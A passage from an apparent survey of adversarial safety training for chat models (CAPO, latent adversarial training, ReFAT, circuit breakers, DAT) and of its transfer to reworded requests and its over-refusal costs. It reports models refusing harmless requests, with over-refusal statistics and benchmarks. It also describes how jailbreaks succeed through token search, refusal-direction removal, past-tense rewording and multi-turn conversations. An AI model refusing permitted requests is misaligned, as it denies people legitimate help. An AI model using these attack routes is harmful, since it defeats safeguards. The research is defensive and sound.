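and p₀ is the original model, which sees the request without the attack. If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. Under attack, the trained model should then favour the refusal over the harmful answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original does without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, so the model gains nothing by suppressing the harmful answer indefinitely.

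CAPO uses no utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with p₀ keeps the model close to the original and prevents it from refusing everything. This protection is indirect because the loss includes only harmful requests.

The attack during training was essential to CAPO. Training with it lowered the success rate of the token search on Gemma by 52.5 points, while the same preference loss without an attack lowered it by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. Training with a single large gradient step as the attack lowered it by 62.5 points, so the training attack doesn't need many steps. The paper doesn't report a test with random noise of the same size, although such noise accounted for much of the benefit in pretrained classifiers.

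### Latent adversarial training: attacks on hidden layers

An attacker can also perturb the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part f, which turns the input into hidden states, and a second part g, which turns those into an output. They then train on

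minimise over θ: Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with the perturbation applied inside the network instead of to the input. The attack is untargeted, so it only raises the loss on the correct answer.

Researchers attack hidden states because these represent the input more abstractly than tokens do, so a failure that only a few rare inputs trigger may be easier to produce by changing the hidden states directly. But some perturbed states cannot arise from any real input. To limit this, Casper and colleagues keep each perturbed value within the range found in the current batch of examples.

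They wanted to prepare models for differences between development and use that nobody can specify in advance. This aim is closer to handling ordinary distribution shift than defending against known attacks is, but they tested only backdoors and new kinds of attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants through poisoned training data and later triggers with a chosen input.

One of their experiments used Ziegler and colleagues' task of detecting injuries in stories. Overall, training on perturbed hidden states best balanced ordinary performance with resistance to human-written attacks, but its advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was only about 1%. At some points on the trade-off, perturbing embeddings or adding random noise to the hidden layer worked better. In some settings, adversarial training on either hidden states or embeddings made a language model more susceptible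 to its backdoor.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. Their attacker minimises

−log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y | x, δ))

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The model minimises the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged. In Llama 2 7B, the attacker perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. It changes only the hidden states of the request, leaving those of the answer alone. The researchers combined this with attacks on the embeddings.

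Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version whose attacker had no target and only made the refusal less likely. Compared with the targeted version, it resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse, but did much worse against the token search and against attacks that write the opening of the model's answer. The untargeted training reduced general performance less.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried two utility terms, both on requests without any attack. One is ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat answers, and the other penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's. A good model may give a particular UltraChat answer a low probability because it would have written something better, but ordinary fine-tuning pushes it toward that answer from the start of training. The KL penalty starts at zero, because the two models are identical, and grows only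 as the new model drifts. They found that the KL version generally preserved performance better, and they used it for the more capable Llama 3.

### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, avoid the gradient search. They build on Arditi and colleagues' (2024) finding that chat models' refusals depend largely on one direction in their hidden states. They find this direction by averaging the hidden states at the end of harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones.

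Their method, ReFAT, removes this direction while the model learns to refuse. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, a hidden state h becomes

h − r̂(r̂ · h)

For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction then lies along the first coordinate, and removing it changes a harmful request at (2.8, 1.7) to (0, 1.7). To refuse the request, the model has to use the second coordinate.

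ReFAT trains on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, plus 150 harmless requests that look risky. It recomputes the direction every four updates, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the model's hidden states change as it learns. On harmful requests, it trains the model to refuse, and with a set probability it removes the direction from the hidden states while doing so. The loss has toward and utility terms but no away term. The direction is removed only during training, not when the finished model runs.

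There is good evidence that attacks work through the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of attack on three models and found that successful ones moved the hidden states against this direction far more than chance would explain. Restoring the usual value along this direction made most of the attacks fail.

The evidence that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation is weaker. In a comparison with 99 random directions, the refusal direction was among the most harmful when taken from the last few layers. But random directions are a weak baseline in a space with so many dimensions, and a gradient search might find a much more harmful perturbation.

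If a model can learn to refuse without one direction, it may simply come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore repeat the procedure:

1. Use gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with all of these directions removed at every layer and token.
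4. On harmless requests, leave the hidden states intact and penalise any KL divergence from the original model.
5. Start again with the updated model, for ten rounds in all.

Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from a finished Llama 3 8B, and it gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests. The figure was 97% for a model whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. However, the last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. They suspect that the later rounds produced refusal mechanisms that no single direction can describe.

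Their experiments also isolate the effect of the utility term. With a weight of 0, Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests. Raising the weight to 2 increased compliance to 94.5%, while the average attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

Another method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and adds training examples in which the beginning of the answer is already harmful. All these methods change how the model processes a fixed list of harmful requests, whereas Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training widens the range of requests.

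### Circuit breakers: no attacker in the loop

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) change a model's hidden states without attacking the model during training. They reason that a harmful answer involves similar hidden states whichever prompt produces it, so if the model can no longer use those states, developers do not need to anticipate the prompt.

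Their method trains LoRA adapters while keeping a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It minimises

c₁ × max(0, cos(a, b)) + c₂ × ‖a′ − b′‖

where a and b are the hidden states of the original and the new model on harmful text, and a′ and b′ are their hidden states on text whose handling should stay the same. At the start the models are identical, so the cosine similarity of a and b is 1. Training reduces it to 0, at which point the new states are perpendicular to the old ones and the penalty stops. The weight c₁ starts high and c₂ starts near zero, and by the end they are equal.

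Zou and colleagues delete the requests from the harmful text and keep only the answers, because a model that already refuses well would not normally enter harmful states when given a harmful request. The text used to preserve the model's normal behavior includes UltraChat conversations and harmless requests that look risky. For Llama 3, they added refusals to this text so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

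The first term resembles the away term in the three-part loss, and the second resembles the utility term. There is no toward term, so an interrupted answer can turn into nonsense instead of a polite refusal. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate with a modified attack on the embeddings, so the robustness originally reported may be too high.

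### Paired prompts and corrected reasoning

Consistency training starts from pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a plain harmful request and a version wrapped in a fictional scenario. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) compared two forms of it. One fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the plain one. The other trains the model's hidden states to match on the tokens the two prompts share. Matching answers protected better against attacks, but matching hidden states barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Neither form needs researchers to write refusals. The model generates its own training answers, so they don't go out of date when the model changes.

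Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on answers generated in advance teaches a model to memorise their wording. In their method, the model being trained writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were a response to the plain prompt. The training signal for a token is

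log p(token | wrapped prompt) − log p₀(token | plain prompt)

Suppose the new model begins its answer with "Sure". It gives that opening a probability of 60% after the wrapped prompt, while the original model gives it 1% after the plain prompt. The difference in log probability is log 60 ≈ 4.1, so training makes the opening less likely. If the answer begins with "Sorry", at 10% for the new model and 90% for the original, the difference is −2.2, so training makes that opening more likely. The average difference over many of the new model's answers estimates the KL divergence of the new model from the original.

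The method depends on the original model behaving well on the plain prompt, so it can't teach a refusal that the original lacks. It also has no inner search for a worst case. The wrapped prompts for its training against attacks came from public collections, and the pairs stay fixed throughout. It is therefore closely related to adversarial training rather than a form of it, much as R3F's consistency penalty is to SMART.

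Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can go wrong partway through. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored the steps of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and of a version with safety training. In responses they selected for starting safely and ending harmfully, the steps became steadily more harmful. In other responses, a small, unnecessary worry about a harmless request grew into a refusal. The researchers attribute these failures to safety training that shows models only flawless reasoning and so doesn't train them to recover from mistakes.

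AdvChain gives a model practice in correcting its own reasoning, using 1,000 altered reasoning traces. In 800 of them, a stronger model has inserted a step that starts to justify a harmful request, followed by a step that points out the danger and returns to a refusal. The other 200 concern harmless requests and contain an unnecessary doubt, followed by a correction and a helpful answer. The model being trained is then fine-tuned on the traces with the ordinary next-token loss.

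AdvChain calls its traces adversarial because the flawed steps act as attacks on the model's reasoning. But those steps are not chosen to maximise the current model's loss, so the method is closer to training on a fixed set of hard examples. The loss also covers the whole trace, including the flawed step, so the model learns to write the mistake as well as the correction. Leaving the flawed step out of the loss would separate these two effects.

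### What the training costs

Yu and colleagues counted forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which needs one of each.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | Tokens | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | Hidden states | 11 | 11 |
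| ReFAT | Refusal direction | 1.5 | 1 |

The ReFAT paper says R2D2 requires 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio counts only forward passes. When backward passes are included, the ratio implied by the paper's table is about 1,030. CAT and latent adversarial training each require about nine times as many passes as ReFAT.

Similar care is needed with the claim by Xhonneux and colleagues that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, and the same count gives about 708 for CAT. Both ratios assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but *HarmBench* reports 500, which would reduce them to about 75 and 177. Timings support the lower figures. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s), while CAT's 780 updates, at 3.2 seconds each, would take about 42 minutes on one A100, or about 185 times less.

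Counting passes can also exaggerate the difference in GPU time. Targeted latent adversarial training used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. This is probably because a token search consists almost entirely of forward passes, which a GPU can run in large batches.

Coalson and Hong call the overhead of their ten rounds negligible compared with fine-tuning on trillions of tokens. Each round uses about 10,000 examples, so the whole procedure still takes several times as much compute as a single round. AdvChain requires much less training. Zhu, Wu and colleagues made five passes through 1,000 traces in batches of 128, or about 40 updates, on eight consumer GPUs.

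### Why the accuracy gains of classifiers may not return

CAT perturbs embeddings much as FreeLB does, and FreeLB usually raised ordinary accuracy. But FreeLB limits the total perturbation of the input, which leaves less for each token in a longer text, while CAT limits each token separately. With ε at 5% of the average embedding norm, CAT can move a 20-token request by up to 22% of that norm in total, and with ε at 30%, by up to 134%. R2D2 can add whole tokens, and ReFAT has no ε because it removes everything along the refusal direction.

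As with image classifiers, researchers have to set the budget high enough to resist real attacks, so they can't tune it only for ordinary accuracy. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying ε and β. At one extreme, the models resisted attacks but had lost all their general ability. At the other, they were slightly more capable than the original and less resistant to attack. Settings that are useless for defence may therefore still give a small gain in accuracy.

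Another difference is that a film review comes with its label, while for a harmful request the developer chooses one refusal from many acceptable answers. The model is then trained to give that refusal even under a large perturbation. If the perturbation makes the request look harmless inside the model, the model learns to refuse requests that look harmless. ReFAT does this deliberately, which is one reason it needs harmless examples that look risky. Word swaps caused the same problem when they changed a review's meaning but kept its label.

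Classifiers were trained on attacked examples from the same task they were tested on, but most safety training of chat models perturbs only the harmful requests, not the utility data. No term in the loss rewards stable answers to arithmetic questions, so any improvement in arithmetic would be a side effect. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of chats can also damage arithmetic directly.

The baseline is also harder to beat. FreeLB compared its classifier with one fine-tuned on the same examples without an attack. Researchers usually compare a safety-trained chat model with the finished model they started from, which its developer had already tuned on far more data. In tests by Yu and colleagues, refusal training without any attack lowered the conversation scores of all three models. Comparing a safety-trained model with the original therefore mixes the effect of the attack with that of further fine-tuning.

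Unlike the other methods, untargeted latent adversarial training perturbs the ordinary examples that the model is learning from. Casper and colleagues report that perturbing a well-chosen layer usually gave better performance on unattacked data than perturbing the inputs or embeddings. NEFTune also added its random noise to ordinary requests, and it improved the conversation scores of instruction-tuned models. Perturbing the utility data as well as the harmful requests might therefore recover some of the benefit that classifiers showed.

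## Harmful requests in forms the training did not contain

Adversarial safety training usually starts from a fixed list of harmful requests, most of them short and in English. A model may learn to refuse these requests even under a strong attack, yet still answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or comes at the end of a long conversation. Researchers have measured transfer to new attacks much more often than transfer to natural rewordings.

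### Other attacks and larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied transfer between attacks in Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, all fine-tuned as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. In each round of adversarial training, a token search added text to the end of 200 more examples, and the classifier then trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out text usually stayed the same or rose.

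At every size, this training also helped against a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. It helped less when the text was added elsewhere. When the text came 90% of the way through the message, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance on the spam task, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Larger models therefore seem to generalise further from the attacks they trained on. But no model reliably resisted text added at the start, though Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed.

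Size alone did not reliably protect models. Before adversarial training, the token search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on IMDb and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same resistance. When the defender doubled the compute used for training, the attacker could maintain the same success rate with less than double their previous compute. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew.

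All of these shifts are adversarial, and the models are classifiers, so the results provide little evidence of how a chat model responds to someone who simply phrases a request differently.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler change. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, 20 times each, and counted a request as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. Their eight main models included R2D2, which was trained to refuse harmful requests altered by a token search. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded against R2D2, according to three judges.

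| Judge | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 56 | 65 |
| Fixed rules | 34 | 79 | 87 |

R2D2's measured failure rate differs across the three judges, but it increased greatly under all of them. Some of the increase comes from making 20 attempts. Against GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeded 88% of the time. Some past-tense questions are also reasonable questions about history, so an answer is not always a failure.

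Adversarial training did not prevent this problem in R2D2, but the experiment does not show whether it made the problem better or worse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the model R2D2 started from. R2D2 was also the model most likely to answer direct requests, according to two of the judges, so its refusals were already weak.

Adding past-tense examples to the training data largely fixed the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. The refusals therefore carried over easily to new topics in the same tense, and the earlier failures came from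 a lack of past-tense training examples.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety tuning on some forms of request did not carry over to most unseen forms. In general, such training can remove a behavior on the inputs it covers but leave that behavior in place on others.

### Longer conversations

Conversation length can matter as much as wording. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse even when the response already began with part of a harmful answer. Their main method, W-DOOR, also makes harmful answers less likely and gives extra weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal. This is not strictly adversarial training, because the harmful beginnings do not adapt to the model as it trains.

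The researchers then tested the models on the form used in training, on token-search attacks with requests from another benchmark, and on conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. The table shows attack success rates (%) for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Answer already begun | Token search | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 |
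| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 21.3 |

W-DOOR removed nearly all the failures on the form it trained on and more than two-thirds of those under the token search, but only about a seventh of those in conversations. The Llama conversation scores are all multiples of 1/94, so the test probably had 94 conversations, and W-DOOR reduced the number of failures by about seven. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced the conversation failure rate more, from 55.4% to 34.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that transfer was weak because the refusal training lacked long conversations.

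Circuit breakers did worse than W-DOOR when an answer had already begun, but much better in conversations. This may be because their training leaves out the harmful requests. However, the circuit-breaker model was a published model with its own training data, so the difference may not come from the method.

### Sampling the ways people ask

Hu and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because most adversarial training focuses on finding the worst perturbation near each training prompt. Such training can cover close variations of those prompts very well and still miss most of the ways people would ask for the same thing. Kaushik and colleagues had found a related gap in question answering, where training only on questions that fooled a model left out many common kinds of question.

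Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts before attacking them. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is suited to producing an answer from a request. A diffusion model can also work backwards:

1. Give the diffusion model a harmful answer and leave the request blank.
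2. Sample many requests that could plausibly have led to that answer.
3. Keep the 16 that make the answer most likely under the chat model being trained.
4. Perturb the embeddings of those requests to make the harmful answer more likely still, as in CAT.
5. Train the model towards a refusal and away from the harmful answer, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless requests.

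The embedding attack takes 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B. The formal perturbation budget is so large that in practice only the number and size of the steps limit the attack.

Hu and colleagues also give a bound on the error from using generated prompts. Let q(x | y) be the real distribution of requests x that lead to a harmful answer y, and p(x | y) the diffusion model's version of it. Suppose that the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of requests, averages η. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

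|average attacked loss under q − average attacked loss under p| ≤ 2Mη

For example, if M is 5 and η is 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1. But nobody knows the real distribution of harmful requests or can measure η directly as a result. DAT also trains on the 16 most effective prompts, not a plain sample from p. The bound is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works.

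The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. "Garbled" means random changes to spelling and word order, and "diffusion" means requests written by a diffusion model. The "any" column shows the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column shows the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that the model answered. MixAT combines token attacks with embedding attacks.

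| Training | Token search | Garbled | Diffusion | Any | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT without embedding attacks | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

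CAT and latent adversarial training stopped almost all the garbled requests and most of the token searches, but hardly any of the diffusion attacks. DAT did well against all three. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded for 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

Llama models trained with DAT and CAT answered the same share of the harmless requests, about 20 percentage points less than the original model. On Qwen, the share fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with CAT. Circuit breakers scored much higher on this measure, but their training data included the test questions. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings on Llama, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than CAT and MixAT at comparable levels of helpfulness.

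DAT's advantage depends heavily on the diffusion attack, which finds requests in much the same way as DAT's training does. The test is therefore partly in-distribution for DAT but out-of-distribution for the other methods. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense and translated requests, but the main results have no separate scores for either.

The scores also measure the worst case over many attempts. If each of 1,000 rewordings had an independent 0.2% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tried them all would have an 86% chance of getting at least one. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of 88% and still refuse nearly every ordinary rewording.

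DAT without the embedding attacks had the lowest success rate for diffusion prompts, 23%, and answered more harmless requests. Diffusion prompts are the test closest to natural rewording, and there the wider range of training prompts lowered the success rate while the embedding attacks' search for a worst case added no benefit, though that search was essential against garbled text. Each row is a single trained model, so the 9-point difference between the two versions of DAT on diffusion prompts may not be reliable.

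Two further experiments support the importance of coverage. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16, diffusion attack success on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while helpfulness stayed about the same. But adding prompts is not enough if they leave out the requests that work. With the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000 instead of the 16 most effective, the attack success rate was 61%, worse than with one effective prompt.

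### Can attacks inside the model cover many wordings?

The opposing view is that generating more prompts is unnecessary. A chat model may have similar representations of an English request, its translation and a paraphrase, so a strong attack on those representations could cover all of them at once. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly hypothesise that translations share internal representations while different tenses need distinct ones, which would explain why refusals tend to carry over between languages but not between tenses.

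In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with several existing methods, including DAT, and scored them separately on translated requests and on requests written as code. The scores below are average harmfulness ratings, where lower is better, so they are not comparable with the success rates above.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, translated / code | Llama 3 8B, translated / code | Mistral 7B, translated / code |
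|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.8 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 22.3 | 34.5 / 25.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.4 / 19.9 | 4.2 / 19.2 | 11.3 / 22.8 |
| ReFAT | 5.9 / 18.9 | 4.6 / 18.7 | 10.7 / 22.3 |
| DAT | 6.0 / 19.4 | 4.1 / 19.0 | 9.9 / 21.4 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 3.7 / 6.3 | 3.5 / 8.3 | 6.2 / 8.9 |

The results for translated requests support the opposing view. Latent adversarial training lowered the harmfulness of answers to these requests by 58% to 67%, and DAT was only slightly better. DAT's generated requests were probably in the same language as the harmful answers they came from, so they may have added little variety in language. But latent adversarial training lowered the scores for code by only 12% to 15%, and DAT did not solve that problem either.

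Chen and colleagues think the usual latent attacks are too alike, because an attacker that always pushes the model towards one fixed answer, or removes one refusal direction, keeps producing the same kind of failure. Their attacker learns 512 directions and adds them, one at a time, to the hidden states in an early layer. It searches for directions that cause large changes in a later layer, consistent across requests but different from one another, without using a harmful answer as a target.

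To do this, it maximises the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns are the average changes that each direction causes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Suppose two directions each cause a change of length 3. The nuclear norm is 3 + 3 = 6 if the changes are perpendicular but only 3√2 ≈ 4.2 if they are identical, so the attacker gains by finding a second kind of failure. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these directions and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

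This method had by far the lowest scores for code on all three models. Some of the learned directions made the model respond to plain requests in code, in another language or in a role, which may explain the improvement. So attacks inside the model can cover forms missing from the training prompts if they are varied enough. The comparison doesn't include past-tense requests, where the argument from shared representations is weakest.

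The evidence that variety itself is the cause is less complete. In an experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with a single targeted attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than the number of directions. But the experiment had no control with 64 similar directions, so the gain over a single attack could come from having more directions or from dropping the fixed target.

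Developers can also include many languages in the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual safety training built from templates. One resulting model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of disguised harmful requests, averaged over languages, but refused 11.7% of harmless requests in similar disguises. The paper treats all versions of a request as one family when it calculates confidence intervals, because a model that fails on a request in French is more likely to fail on it in Spanish. Testing the same requests in many languages therefore provides less independent evidence than testing an equal number of unrelated requests.

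### Choosing prompts for coverage

If a model represents differently worded requests in similar ways, developers could use those similarities to choose a small but varied training set. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 attack prompts from 32 papers and recorded Mistral 7B's hidden states for each. In a two-dimensional plot of those states, prompts from different papers often lay close together, although such a plot can make distant points look close.

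They then chose training prompts one at a time, always taking the one farthest in hidden-state space from those already chosen. They measured distance in 25 dimensions, which kept 73% of the variation. They fine-tuned the model on 50 to 100 of these prompts plus a fixed set of harmless instructions, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen prompts. The table shows how many of about 2,000 new attacks each model explicitly refused.

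| Training prompts | WildJailbreak, chosen / random | Combined attacks, chosen / random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 / 125 | 174 / 169 |
| 80 | 437 / 402 | 690 / 660 |
| 90 | 452 / 437 | 824 / 795 |
| 100 | 498 / 461 | 940 / 905 |

Choosing training prompts for coverage helped at every training set size Kang and colleagues tried, but the number of prompts mattered much more. On WildJailbreak, 80 chosen prompts worked as well as 90 random ones. On the combined attacks, choosing for coverage helped only as much as adding about two prompts. Even the best model refused fewer than half of the attacks, so these results are about learning from very little data and may not hold for training sets of thousands of prompts.

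There is also evidence that more varied training data does not always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which check conversations for harmful or misaligned behavior, on kinds of failure missing from their training data. Adding other kinds of failure to that data reliably improved detection of scheming, but had little effect on some test sets and made detection worse on others. Guard models classify text instead of answering it, so chat models may respond differently to more varied training.

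## Harmless requests that adversarially trained models refuse

Training a chat model to refuse more kinds of harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Hu and colleagues found this with both CAT and DAT. Over-refusal is a failure under ordinary distribution shift, because the people asking are not trying to fool the model.

### Three tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use words often found in harmful ones. When asked one of them, "Where can I buy a can of coke?", Llama 2 replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

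The researchers read every answer and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but also answers. Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, the figures were 14% and 15.6%, so refusal rates are comparable only if the system prompt stays the same. They also depend on the scoring method. GPT-4's refusal rate was 8.4% when scored by hand but 13.2% when scored by a search for typical refusal phrases, which counted its condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal.

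XSTest leaves out long requests, conversations and languages other than English. Some of its questions are unlikely in real use, such as why white grapes should not have children. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) say in *OR-Bench* that XSTest soon became too easy for the best models, and they used language models to produce a much larger test. One model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on which of these were harmless. The finished test has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

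No human checked most of the prompts in OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models should refuse harmful prompts, so these could make up a larger share of the hard subset than of the full set.

WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), includes harmless requests worded like attacks, for example with role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Language models wrote these prompts from tactics found in real chats, so they don't fully resemble what users type. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused these harmless prompts 17.5% of the time. It refused about 9% of them on all four attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, that figure would be about 0.1%, so the refusals are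 concentrated on particular prompts.

Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals, so these tests use prompts that models are likely to refuse. Their results therefore don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests.

### What a few percentage points can cost

Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and safety training raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 5% while lowering the success rate of harmful requests from 50% to 10%. For every 1,000 requests, the model then refuses about 30 more harmless ones and blocks an average of 0.4 more harmful ones, which is 75 extra refusals of harmless requests for each additional harmful request blocked.

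The rise may apply only to harmless requests that look risky. If these make up 1 in 50 harmless requests, there are about 20 in every 1,000, and a 3-point rise adds only 0.6 refusals. A developer therefore needs to know how common such requests are before using an XSTest score to estimate how much over-refusal will affect users. Answering a dangerous request can also do more harm than refusing a harmless one. Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer, and blocking one very dangerous request could justify refusing 30 or even 75 harmless questions.

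### Over-refusal during R2D2 training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral 7B through 500 updates of R2D2, the method that trains against a changing pool of token attacks. They also trained a copy with standard fine-tuning on UltraChat conversations. At several points they tried the same fixed set of HarmBench attacks on both models, ran XSTest, and had three people rate the answers to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which version had written them. They also ran a new token search against each of three R2D2 versions.

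In the table, the first figure in each pair is for R2D2 and the second is for standard fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Updates | Fixed attacks that succeeded | New attacks that succeeded (R2D2 only) | XSTest questions refused | Answers at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 50.5 | 0 | 100 / 6.4 | 0 / 93.3 |
| 100 | 0 / 57.0 | – | 100 / 8.0 | – |
| 250 | 3.5 / 58.8 | 41.5 | 66.4 / 7.6 | 63.3 / 98.3 |
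| 500 | 25.0 / 57.8 | 61.3 | 22.8 / 7.6 | 86.7 / 100 |

After 50 updates, the R2D2 model blocked every attack because it refused everything, including all 60 harmless prompts. As it became useful again, it also became easier to attack. Results from the fixed attacks understate this increase in vulnerability, because a new token search against the final version succeeded 61.3% of the time.

The final model refused 13.3% of these prompts, while the model with standard fine-tuning refused none. When the final model did answer, its answers were not obviously worse. Raters called 25.0% of its answers fully helpful, compared with 21.7% for standard fine-tuning, a difference of two answers out of 60.

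This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. The model with standard fine-tuning never trained on refusals, so some or all of R2D2's over-refusal could come from training on refusals rather than from the attack. A third model, trained on the same refusals without attacks, would separate the two effects. The study also covers only one model and one random seed. The R2D2 model in *HarmBench* resisted a similar token search much better, so this run may not be typical.

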